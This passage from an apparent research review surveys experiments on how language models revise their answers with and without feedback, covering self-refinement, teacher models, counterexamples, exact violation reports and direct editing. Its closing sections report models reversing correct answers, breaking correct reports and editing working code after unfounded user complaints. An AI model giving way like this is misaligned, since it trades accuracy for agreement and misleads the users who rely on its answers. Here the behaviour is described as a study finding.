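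The 2% is a share of all reflections, many of which followed a correct answer, so it does not mean that the models fixed only 2% of their errors. It also excludes mistakes a model corrected before reaching its first candidate answer, and much of the useful revision in a chain of thought may happen at that stage.

DeepSeek-R1 often keeps checking its work after giving an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), this checking corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. Most of the time, the model repeated its earlier reasoning and found little new.

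A separate request to revise did not help DeepSeek-R1 either. Lee and colleagues found that its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn and contained far fewer signs of checking. In one example, the model had approved its earlier solution as complete by the third turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher at every turn when it could reason for longer, but the later turns still added little.

Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models revise better than comparable ordinary models. In one of their comparisons, between two versions of the same Qwen3 model, the reasoning version gained 1.4 percentage points over five turns, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. But the ordinary version had started at 20.9% and still had the higher final score, 19.3% against 17.4%.

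Tie and colleagues also say that extra correction adds only marginal gains for reasoning models, but their evidence is weak. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini appear only in their table of first attempts. They tested the correction methods on DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that learned partly from R1's reasoning, and on QwQ-32B, which often improved a lot from a suspiciously low baseline.

The reasoning models tested so far usually gain little from a further prompt to revise. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the prompt raised the overall pass rate by at most 2.6 points and lowered it for about half of the reasoning models. The strongest models in these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

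### Errors not found and errors not fixed

To learn why self-refinement failed, Lee and colleagues gave two models the full checklist without saying which items their responses had missed. After five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems, compared with 31.3% when it revised without the list. Llama-3.1-70B passed 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. In the guided condition, where the models learned which items they had failed, Gemini passed 94.7% and Llama passed 69.7%. For Gemini, seeing the criteria therefore added about 44 points, and learning which ones it had failed added about another 19.

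Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the models can fix their work but cannot tell what needs fixing. That is probably right in part, but a checklist can also contain information the model never had. An essay question may not mention everything the examiners want. Models also drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may give away part of a solution. A model that misses an unstated requirement lacked information rather than overlooked an error, like the agent that nobody told about cancelled bookings. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to put the checklist in the first prompt and measure how much revision still improved the answers.

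In a further test, the feedback covered only half of the checklist. The models dealt with the items it covered but still struggled with the others. The feedback seems to have helped because of its specific content. If it had only prompted the models to look more carefully, both halves should have improved.

The puzzles used by Tyen and colleagues are a clearer example of unnoticed errors, because each solution contained everything needed to find the mistake and untrained people could find it. Tie and colleagues attributed 32.9% of self-correction failures on GPQA and a mathematics test to faulty reasoning steps, and 22.0% to wrong facts or outdated evidence. Rereading can in principle expose a faulty step, but it is unlikely to expose a fact that the model learned wrongly.

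The models that cannot fix a known problem are mainly small ones. Even with a list of the items it had failed, Llama-3.1-8B failed about 70% of the problems after five turns, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed 77%. Claude Opus 4.1 failed fewer than 2%. Size and general ability do not fully explain the differences, since GPT-5 reached only 79.0% with guidance while the older and weaker o3-mini reached 98.2%. The 10,000-token limit may have cut some of GPT-5's work short.

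## Experiments that compare a model teacher with plain retrying

Another language model can comment on a failed attempt even when no checklist like the one in RefineBench is available. Several experiments have compared giving the student model such comments with letting it retry without them.

### GPT-4 as a simulated user

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of this kind with *MINT*, a collection of 586 problems in reasoning, programming and simulated household tasks. Each model had up to five turns to run Python code or propose an answer, and could propose at most two answers. In the control condition, a "lazy user" replied "Your answer is wrong" to a wrong first proposal and gave no other help. In the main condition, GPT-4 played the user and commented on every turn.

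GPT-4's comments raised the success rates of the 20 other models by 1.7 to 17.2 percentage points. GPT-3.5's rate, for example, rose from 36.2% to 51.4%. When GPT-4 commented on its own work, its success rate fell from 69.5% to 68.8%.

Both conditions allowed five turns, so extra turns cannot explain the gains. But GPT-4 could solve far more of the problems than any student model it advised. Its comments may have helped because they identified errors, or because they contained steps that the student could not have worked out. Wang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They did not test each student with its own comments, and they had no condition with independent retries.

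Comments on every turn added 15.1 points for GPT-3.5, comments only on proposed answers added 4.1, and a bare "good" or "bad" on every turn added 2.7. Much of the gain therefore came from detailed comments given while the model was still working.

The choice of teacher also mattered. With GPT-3.5 as the student, seven teachers changed its success rate by between −14.0 and +15.2 points. Comments from Llama-2-70B-chat caused the largest drop, and comments from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window lowered the rate by 10.4 points. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct solved the fewest problems of the seven, but its comments raised the student's rate by 3.2 points.

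To check whether GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for a person, Wang and colleagues had two annotators write comments on 113 recorded attempts. Two other annotators judged GPT-4's comments at least as helpful as the human ones in 91.2% of cases. GPT-3.5 scored 33.6% after one comment from GPT-4 and 32.7% after one from a person. However, the problems came from existing test sets, so the annotators, unlike real users, had no wishes of their own to express.

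### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał and colleagues separated the two roles more fully. They took 13 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families. Every model served as student to every model, including itself, which makes 169 pairs for each of four sets of problems:

- Omni-MATH, with 512 olympiad-level mathematics problems
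- Codeforces, with 512 competitive programming problems
- BBEH Linguini, with 300 language puzzles in which the model has to learn new rules
- ARC-AGI-1, with 400 puzzles in which the model infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one

Each episode followed the ten-attempt protocol described earlier. The teacher received the problem and the failed attempt but not the correct answer, and was instructed to identify the most important mistake without revealing the final answer. In the main runs, the student received the problem, its latest attempt and the latest comment, but no earlier attempts or comments.

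The "best teacher" for each student is whichever of the 13 models led to the highest final score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts (acc@10), averaged over students, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Problems | Unguided revision | Self-feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 (+20.7) | 48.6 (+24.7) | 52.1 (+28.3) | 60.5 (+36.9) |
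| Codeforces | 52.8 (+17.8) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 60.4 (+27.2) | 68.7 (+35.1) |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0 (+7.6) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 14.4 (+10.7) | 21.6 (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2 (+11.6) | 26.9 (+17.1) | 27.8 (+17.8) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

On Omni-MATH, students with their best teacher gained 36.9 points over their first attempts. Unguided revision alone produced 20.7 of those points (56%). Self-feedback added another 4.0 (11%), and the remaining 12.2 (33%) required the best available teacher. On the other three sets, unguided revision produced between 43% and 51% of the gain with the best teacher. Comparing only the first and last scores with a teacher would therefore overstate the teacher's contribution by roughly a factor of two.

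Students recovered from failure less often on harder problems, whatever the method. With the best teacher, they eventually solved about half of the mathematics and programming problems they had first failed, but only about a quarter of the ARC puzzles and less than a fifth of the Linguini puzzles.

### Which models benefit

The average effect of self-feedback is small, but it varies so much between models that the average is a poor guide to whether a particular model should criticise its own work. On Omni-MATH, six models did better with their own comments than with unguided revision, six did worse, and one did equally well. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 34.4% to 62.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%. Results were similarly mixed on Linguini, where the two larger Gemma models and most of the Qwen models improved, while the GPT-OSS models and the two smaller Gemma models got worse.

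External teachers also helped some students much more than others. Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.6% of the Omni-MATH problems by unguided revision and 51.8% with Gemma4-26B as its teacher. GPT-OSS-120B improved only from 67.8% to 69.7% with the same teacher.

The large gain for Llama is less useful if both models are available. Gemma4-26B solved 67.2% of the problems with its own comments, so giving it the problem would be better than having it teach Llama. A weaker teacher can sometimes help a stronger student, but Qwen3.5-9B, which solved only 34.4% by unguided revision, added little to what Gemma4-31B could do alone. Gemma4-31B reached 72.9% with Qwen's comments and 71.5% with its own.

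Averaged over all pairs, the first revision after a comment produced 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain, depending on the problem set, and the first five attempts produced 70.8% to 86.8%. Later turns helped mainly on hard problems, especially the ARC puzzles.

### Student ability and teacher ability

Cupiał and colleagues then asked how well the choice of student or teacher model predicts a pair's gain. The choice of student explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gain, depending on the problem set, while the choice of teacher explained only 1.3% to 12.4%. Their appendix gives slightly different ranges with an equally large contrast. They conclude that the main limit on improvement is the student's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct next attempt.

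The data don't fully support that conclusion. The gain in this calculation includes everything the student would have gained by retrying alone, so a model that recovers well by itself counts as good at using feedback. In the Omni-MATH results, students that gained more from unguided revision also tended to gain more with their best teacher (correlation about 0.75). To isolate the use of feedback, the researchers could subtract each student's unguided gain before dividing up the variation.

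The shares also depend on which models are included. The students ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which hardly improved on the puzzles, to models that solved most of the programming problems. Among students of similar ability, the teacher would probably explain a larger share of the variation.

For a fixed student, the best and worst teachers differed by an average of 15.8 points on Omni-MATH, 16.3 on Codeforces, 11.7 on Linguini and 9.0 on ARC. These differences are large for anyone choosing a model to review an existing agent's work.

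The most accurate solver is often not the best teacher. For each student, Cupiał and colleagues compared how well the teachers solved problems on a first attempt with how well they taught. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.21 on Omni-MATH to 0.53 on Codeforces. In 30% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers, the weaker solver was the better teacher. Gemma4-26B was the best Omni-MATH teacher for 10 of the 13 students, although it solved only about 23% of the problems on its first attempt.

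However, first-attempt accuracy may be a poor measure of Gemma4-26B's mathematical ability. The much smaller Gemma4-E4B solved about 45% on its first attempt, which suggests that something other than mathematics lowered the larger model's score. The larger model may have exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens or failed to give its answer in the required format. Even more strangely, Qwen3.5-27B improved from about 12% to 61.7% through unguided revision alone. Some of the gains from retrying may therefore come from repairing incomplete or badly formatted answers. If so, a better measure of solving ability would remove part of the mismatch between solving and teaching.

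Students' first-attempt scores did not reliably predict their final scores either. On Linguini, GPT-OSS-120B started at 13.7% and reached 25.4%, averaged over its teachers. Gemma4-31B started lower, at 9.5%, but reached 36.8%.

### Giving the teacher the answer

In a smaller experiment with the four Gemma models, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teacher privileged information. The share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini and from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC. On Codeforces, giving the teacher a reference solution raised average accuracy over the ten turns only from 54.7% to 55.6%.

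A likely reason is that the teachers could solve few of the Linguini puzzles themselves and so could seldom say what was wrong, whereas on Codeforces they already saw which tests had failed. Giving the teacher more privileged information did not always help more. On Omni-MATH, average accuracy over the ten turns rose from 42.8% to 47.5% when the teacher had the final answer, and to 47.1% when it had the full worked solution.

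In MINT, GPT-4's comments to GPT-3.5 became more useful for reasoning and programming when GPT-4 had the correct solution. On household tasks, however, having the solution turned a 24.6-point gain from the comments into a 9.0-point loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's actions with one correct sequence and became confused when GPT-3.5 took another route.

A teacher that has the answer might give it away. Cupiał and colleagues had another model check for this on Omni-MATH and Linguini, with Gemma4-26B as the student, and it found leaks in at most 5% of the comments. A comment can also do much of the student's work without stating the answer. In an ARC example from their paper, the teacher had no access to the answer but named the correct rotation for all four parts of the figure, so the student mainly had to carry out the instructions. This help is useful, but it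 depends on the teacher solving the puzzle as well as diagnosing an error.

The Gemma pairs also did better when student and teacher could see five earlier turns instead of one. Average accuracy over the ten turns was 9.4 points higher on Omni-MATH and 12.3 points higher on Codeforces. The Codeforces gain was about 21 points when the teacher was the better solver and about 5 points otherwise. The main experiment kept only one earlier turn, so it probably understates what a capable pair can do.

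### How fair the comparison is

The best-teacher column gives an optimistic estimate because Cupiał and colleagues chose each teacher after seeing the results. An average teacher beat unguided revision by 8.2 points on Omni-MATH, about half the best teacher's 16.6-point advantage. Chance probably explains only part of the difference. If all 13 teachers were equally good, the luckiest would score at most about 4 points above the average on 512 problems, but the actual difference was 8.4. One teacher was best for most students on Omni-MATH, so a short trial might well have identified it.

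A more serious problem is that the Codeforces and ARC comparisons may combine the value of the comments with the value of test reports. On Codeforces, the teacher saw the test report for each failed program, and on ARC it saw a report on how the student's grid differed from the target. Unguided students may have seen neither. The appendix prints their prompt only for Omni-MATH, and that prompt contains no test results. A model that commented on its own attempts did see the reports, so "self-feedback" on these two sets was not strict self-correction.

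Omni-MATH and Linguini give a cleaner comparison because the teacher had neither answers nor test reports for them. Compared with unguided revision, self-feedback raised scores by 4.7 points on Omni-MATH and 0.6 on Linguini, while feedback from the best teacher raised them by 16.6 and 9.6 points.

One of the ARC results also looks wrong. Gemma4-31B solved about 53% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the self-feedback run but only 10.5% in the unguided run, although it had not yet received feedback in either. Without this model, the average advantage of self-feedback on ARC falls from 8.7 points to about 5.

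The comparison also doesn't count the tokens used for the comments. Over ten attempts, a teacher may write nine comments of up to several thousand tokens each, and the unguided student could have used those tokens for more attempts. Since most of the gain comes early, a few extra attempts would probably not make up for the lack of the best teacher on Omni-MATH, but they could offset much of the smaller advantage of self-feedback.

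*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-feedback with a majority vote over independent answers, using the same number of generated tokens for each. The study used three small Qwen2.5 models and two mathematics tests. None of its seven methods was reliably better than the vote. On the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than the vote. Mirzaei did not test an outside teacher or a large model, so these results are mainly evidence against self-feedback in small models.

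Cupiał and colleagues used only short problems with checkable answers and tested no closed models. Their unguided students always saw their latest failed attempt, so the experiment does not show how well independent retries would have worked.

### Independent retries and closed models

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap. They tested 16 models, including several closed ones, and usually allowed five attempts. In one set of problems, the model had to apply detailed specialist instructions, for example by reviewing a podcast against 18 requirements on ethics and safety. For five models on 30 of these tasks, they measured how many of the requirements missed by the first attempt were met by the best later attempt.

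| What the model received between attempts | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Notice that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
| Critique by a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique by a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

All four figures are somewhat inflated because the grader picked the best attempt. Even so, critiques written without the rubric did no better on average than starting again, while critiques written with it doubled the repair rate. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 used the rubric to critique their own work and repaired 77.1% and 76.1% of the missed requirements. The other three models received rubric-based critiques from GPT-5.2 and repaired 69.8% to 74.6%. The benefit thus came mainly from the information in the rubric and did not require a different model as critic.

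On programming problems, the value of a simple failure notice depended on the model. The next table shows the percentage of 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a set of Python tasks, that each of four models solved within five attempts.

| Model | Independent retries | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
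| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 could often work out what was wrong once it saw its failed program and knew that it had failed. DeepSeek and Qwen hardly benefited from this information. A second programming set gave similar results, with a gain of 17 points for Sonnet and almost no change for the other two models. The unguided revision that Cupiał and colleagues used as a baseline resembles the condition with only a failure notice. Unguided revision is probably a fair substitute for independent retries with many models, but some models that are strong at programming do better when they can see their earlier work.

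The models may also have learned from the failed tests what the task required. Yen and colleagues removed 15 of 100 programming tasks because their tests called functions not named in the prompt, and they warn that other defects may remain. If the remaining tests also contain unstated requirements, some of the improvement comes from a clearer task rather than from skill at correcting errors.

Across 26 combinations of model and problem set, the gain from independent retries was almost unrelated to the gain from feedback (a correlation of −0.08). In the Omni-MATH results of Cupiał and colleagues, by contrast, the same students tended to gain in both conditions. The difference may arise because most of the feedback in the 26 combinations drew on the grading criteria. Independent retries also produced no gain in 11 of the combinations, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

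Sequential feedback also often achieved more for the same money. On the specialist tasks, no model solved more than about 14% with five independent attempts, while Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. However, for these tasks Yen and colleagues counted the cost of the attempts but not the cost of the critiques.

Closed models use feedback better on some kinds of problems than on others. On one set of instruction-following tasks, seven models solved 93% to 100% within five attempts when shown which requirements they had failed, compared with 50% to 83% when they retried independently. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the source of the protocol that Cupiał and colleagues adapted, found that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 made only limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns. The teacher knew the solution but revealed it in only 0.3% of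 cases. A likely explanation is that a missed instruction often identifies exactly what to change, whereas a hint about a reasoning problem still leaves most of the problem to solve.

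## Experiments on exact, wrong and differently delivered feedback

Replacing one teacher with another changes many things about the comments at once. Other researchers have kept the task and the student model fixed and varied how precisely the feedback identifies an error, how it reaches the model, or whether it is true.

### Counterexamples and failure counts

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, asked a model to write regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of text and reject all others. In their method, A-CEGIS, a checker returns a counterexample for each wrong attempt, an input on which the attempt fails. The idea comes from earlier work on automatic programming.

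Suppose the pattern should match any string that starts with a capital letter and has at least one more character. The model writes `[A-Z].*`, where `[A-Z]` means a capital letter, the dot means any character and the asterisk means "zero or more". The checker returns "B" as a false positive, a string that the pattern wrongly accepts, which shows that the pattern is too broad. The model can fix this by replacing the asterisk with a plus sign, which means "one or more". If the model had instead written `[A-Z][a-z]+`, which allows only lower-case letters after the capital, the checker could have returned "B7" as a false negative, a string that the pattern wrongly rejects. A report that only said one test had failed would not show whether to widen or narrow the pattern.

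Each of the 30 tasks had a hidden reference pattern and 24 test strings, half of which the reference accepted. After a failed attempt, Gemini 3 Flash Preview received up to two false positives and two false negatives in one condition, a general request to correct itself in another, and the number of failed tests in a third.

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Tasks solved within four turns | Test results fixed for each one broken |
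|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 5 (17%) | not applicable |
| Number of failed tests | 7 (23%) | 1.0 |
| General request to self-correct | 8 (27%) | 0.7 |
| Counterexamples | 27 (90%) | 2.5 |

With only 30 tasks, the differences between 5, 7 and 8 solved tasks could easily be chance. The advantage of counterexamples is too large to put down to chance, but its size is uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks solved is about 73% to 98% with counterexamples and about 12% to 46% with the general request. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy's averages also imply that the two weaker loops often stopped early, after about 3.2 attempts on average on the tasks they failed to solve. One more attempt on each would hardly have closed the gap of 19 tasks. The experiment covers one model and has no condition with independent retries.

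Some of the counterexamples probably also corrected the task description. One description asked for strings that contain "dog", a character or a numeral. The model reasonably wrote a pattern that accepts any string containing "dog", but after more counterexamples it ended up with one that accepts "dog" only on its own. In such cases the model learned from the counterexamples what the reference pattern meant, because it could not have worked this out from the description.

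The counterexamples came from the same 24 strings used for scoring, so a pattern could pass without being correct in general. In a longer run of up to seven turns, the model passed all the tests on all 30 tasks. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for more strings on which the model's pattern and the reference gave different results, and allowed up to two more repairs. Seven of the 30 patterns still failed this check.

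### Feedback written with the answer in view

Counterexamples work well when a program can check the result and a small edit can fix it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models can improve on reasoning and knowledge questions with feedback about as good as it can be without stating the answer.

A solver model attempted a question. If its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini read all the attempts so far, the correct answer and, for some tests, a full worked solution. It then explained which step was wrong and how to reach the right answer. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the explanation. The solver then tried again with the whole history in its prompt. This repeated until the solver answered correctly or reached ten rounds.

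These explanations helped much more than the bare message that the answer was wrong. When told only that its answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved about 47% of the AIME competition problems and 86% of the GPQA science questions. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, it solved 73.3% and 96.5%. Both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so the difference comes from the content of the feedback.

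Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a target, the accuracy a solver would reach if it acted on all the feedback, allowing for faulty feedback. After ten rounds, even the best models remained 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, where solvers had to treat ordinary numbers as if they were in base 16.

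The researchers used o4-mini to classify why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still failed to solve some problems. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63% and 100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", in which the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver did not act on it correctly. The share was 100% on AIME for both versions of the model and on GPQA for the version without extended reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems, so its percentages are based on few failures. Most of the remaining failures involved poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample.

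"Resistance" here includes both models that won't change their answers and models that try to follow a correct hint but fail. A student who is told that the second integral is wrong may likewise agree and still be unable to solve it. The multiple-choice tests show persistence more clearly, because the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback had marked them wrong.

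In the June 2025 version of the paper, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations and found little support for any of them:

- Overconfidence: the average probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict how much it later improved.
- Familiarity: models were not consistently worse at correcting answers about people and things with many Wikipedia page views.
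- Complexity: problems that needed more reasoning steps produced hardly more resistance.
- Difficult questions: different models got stuck on different questions, so a fixed set of unusually hard ones cannot be the whole explanation.

These are fairly weak tests of broad ideas. For example, the probability a model assigns to its words is only a rough measure of its confidence. The results make the simplest versions of these explanations unlikely, but the cause is still unknown.

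The researchers also tried to stop models from repeating themselves. Making the output more random in each round helped little. They then had the solver generate 25 answers per round and discarded any it had already given. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but the models still fell short of the target. Some of the improvement may also come from sampling more answers.

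### Complete reports on every violation

In *Feedback Friction* a language model wrote the comments, so some of them were wrong or unclear. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this problem by choosing tasks that a program can check completely. They gave 19 models three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each:

- *Exact length*: write a text with an exact number of words that includes certain words or phrases.
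- *Lexical*: use given words, sometimes at given positions or at the ends of given sentences.
- *Compositional*: write a given number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For the first kind of task, it might report that the draft had 112 words, needed 8 more to reach 120, and lacked the word "harbour". The model could revise up to eight times, and a case counted as a success only if a single draft met all the requirements. The table gives the success rates of some of the models on the two harder kinds of task.

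| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after eight revisions | Lexical, first draft | Lexical, after eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 52.9 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 51.3 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8 | 68.5 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 47.3 | 65.4 |
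| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 40.2 |

The final success rate, averaged over the three kinds of task, ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The title's warning therefore applies to most of the models, but hardly to the two strongest. On the exact-length tasks, those two almost always failed at first but almost always succeeded after revising with feedback. The scores do not measure whether the final texts were well written.

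The quality of the first drafts does not fully explain the differences between models, which also appeared in the experiments with teachers. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts by GLM, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. Llama did slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested how the weaker models responded to correct instructions by keeping the texts fixed and varying only the number of words to add or remove. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Each model had its own pattern of error, which also appeared on new texts. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more accurate.

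In 79% to 90% of failures, depending on the kind of task, the model produced a complete draft identical to an earlier one. In about half or more of the failures, the last three drafts were the same. More revisions seldom helped. Of 144 selected failures that were continued to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

A long record of failed drafts might lead a model to copy them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the earlier conversation once a model had repeated itself, while keeping its current draft and the latest report. On the exact-length tasks, the chance that the next draft was new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. On the other kinds of task, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely. The old drafts influenced the next one,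 but removing them did not make the models able to carry out the correction.

### A comment compared with a direct correction

Users can often correct an agent's text themselves instead of describing the error in a message. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of this in which the user edits the wrong passage in the model's last response, deletes whatever depended on it, and has the model continue from there. The model no longer sees its original mistake and does not rewrite the parts before the edit.

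In most of the experiments, GPT-5-mini played the user. It received the correct answer and wrote a comment on the earliest serious error without revealing the answer. For ordinary feedback, the student model received this comment as the next message. For in-place feedback, GPT-5-mini also turned the comment into an edit. The student models were five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which solved problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. In-place feedback led to higher accuracy than ordinary feedback on all five sets of problems.

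Another experiment separated two possible reasons. In an intermediate condition, GPT-5-mini made the same kind of edit, but the student received the edited text in a new message and still had the full conversation in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the last of nine revisions. GPQA here omits the answer options.

| Problems and student | Comment in next message | Edited text in next message | Continuing from the edited text |
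|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On the science questions, most of the improvement came from receiving an edited text instead of a comment. This may have little to do with how the feedback was delivered, because GPT-5-mini is much stronger than these students and did some of their work when it wrote the corrected passage. The difference between the last two columns is better evidence about delivery, since both used the same editor. Continuing directly from the edit added 1.6 to 8.0 points.

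Only 40.6% of the editor's changes to Gemma's answers to the mathematics problems were appropriate, so a careful human expert might achieve more.

Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles to examine what happened in each revision. The solution to a puzzle is a grid of cells, such as the name and favourite drink of the person in each house. In every turn, a solver program named up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values. The researchers then measured three things:

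- *Retained* answers: the share of correct cells that stayed correct, which equals one minus the regression rate.
- *Accepted* corrections: the share of the cells named in the feedback that the model corrected.
- *Spontaneous* corrections: the share of wrong cells not named in the feedback that the model corrected anyway.

The last two together determine the incorporation rate. If the feedback names a share f of the wrong cells,

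incorporation rate = f × accepted + (1 − f) × spontaneous

For instance, if a model gets ten cells wrong, the feedback names four, and the model corrects three of those and one other, the incorporation rate is 40%.

With ordinary comments, the models retained over 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they accepted fewer corrections as the conversation grew, with the sharpest drop between the fifth and ninth turns, and their rate of spontaneous corrections eventually fell below 10%. With direct editing, the models accepted more corrections in the later turns and made more spontaneous ones in every turn. They still sometimes reworked the puzzle and overwrote a value the editor had just corrected.

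The conversation history had both good and bad effects. When Choi and colleagues kept only the latest response and comment, the models retained fewer correct cells, but two of the three also made more spontaneous corrections. The researchers suggest that a long history encourages models to copy earlier answers, whether right or wrong. Cupiał and colleagues, by contrast, found that a longer history made larger and newer Gemma models more accurate, so whether it helps may depend on the model.

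Fifteen people who had written scientific papers in English also tried both methods while correcting summaries of papers they knew. On average, they rated direct editing above ordinary comments on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. They gave the highest ratings to a mode that let them choose between the two. Several said comments were better for restructuring a text, or when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it. These are opinions from short sessions with one model, and the researchers did not report whether the final summaries were more accurate.

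Direct editing also does not work with most commercial providers, because they do not let users continue generation from an edited response. The experiments therefore include no closed models.

### Challenges without a reason

The feedback in the experiments so far was mostly correct. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a user questions an answer without knowing whether it is right. In its FlipFlop experiment, ten models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A simulated user then challenged every answer with one of five messages.

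The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The size of the drop varied widely with the wording. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. When the user claimed to have a doctorate in linguistics, accuracy fell by 18 points.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not completely random. They still lowered accuracy, for the reason given by the repeated-revision equation. GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, challenging GPT-4 would have raised its accuracy only if it had started below about 74%, and it started at 88%.

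Models have improved greatly since 2023, but a recent test found that agents still give way to mistaken complaints. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models in three situations. In the first, a model judged whether a fixed piece of code met each requirement, then judged again after a simulated user complained without naming a failing case. In the second, the model had a correct, finished report or calculation, and the user claimed it was wrong. In the third, the mistaken complaint arrived while the model was writing code over several turns. The table gives percentages for the models without special protection.

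| Gemini model | Correct judgments of code reversed | Correct reports broken | Complaints followed by needless code edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4 | 93.3 | not reported |
| 3.5 Flash | 22.6 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| 3.6 Flash | 13.2 | 53.3 | 75.0 |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.7 | 26.7 | 80.0 |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.9 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

The newer models defended their judgments and reports much better, and the newest, Argon, kept all 15 of its correct reports intact. The coding sessions show no such trend. Every model tested there edited its code after more than half of the mistaken complaints, though most of these edits wasted effort without breaking anything. Bui reports the damage in these sessions for only two models. Mistaken complaints led 3.8 Flash to break a working requirement in 5.0% of cases and Argon in 7.9%.

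In the judgment task, an unexplained complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. In the strongest models, confidence fell further when the code was right. One would expect this if the models treat the complaint as evidence even though it contains no information about where an error is.

As Bui told models more forcefully not to change their answers, they rejected more of the mistaken hints but also more of the valid ones. Bui's own method has the model write down its main claims, how it checked them and how confident it is before it reads the user's reply. On the reports, models broke 41 of 75 correct drafts without this method and 9 with it, while the number of faulty drafts they fixed fell only from 24 of 25 to 23. When they wrote the same notes after reading the complaint, they broke 34 correct drafts. The timing of the notes therefore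 mattered more than the notes themselves, perhaps because a model that has already read an objection writes notes that agree with it.

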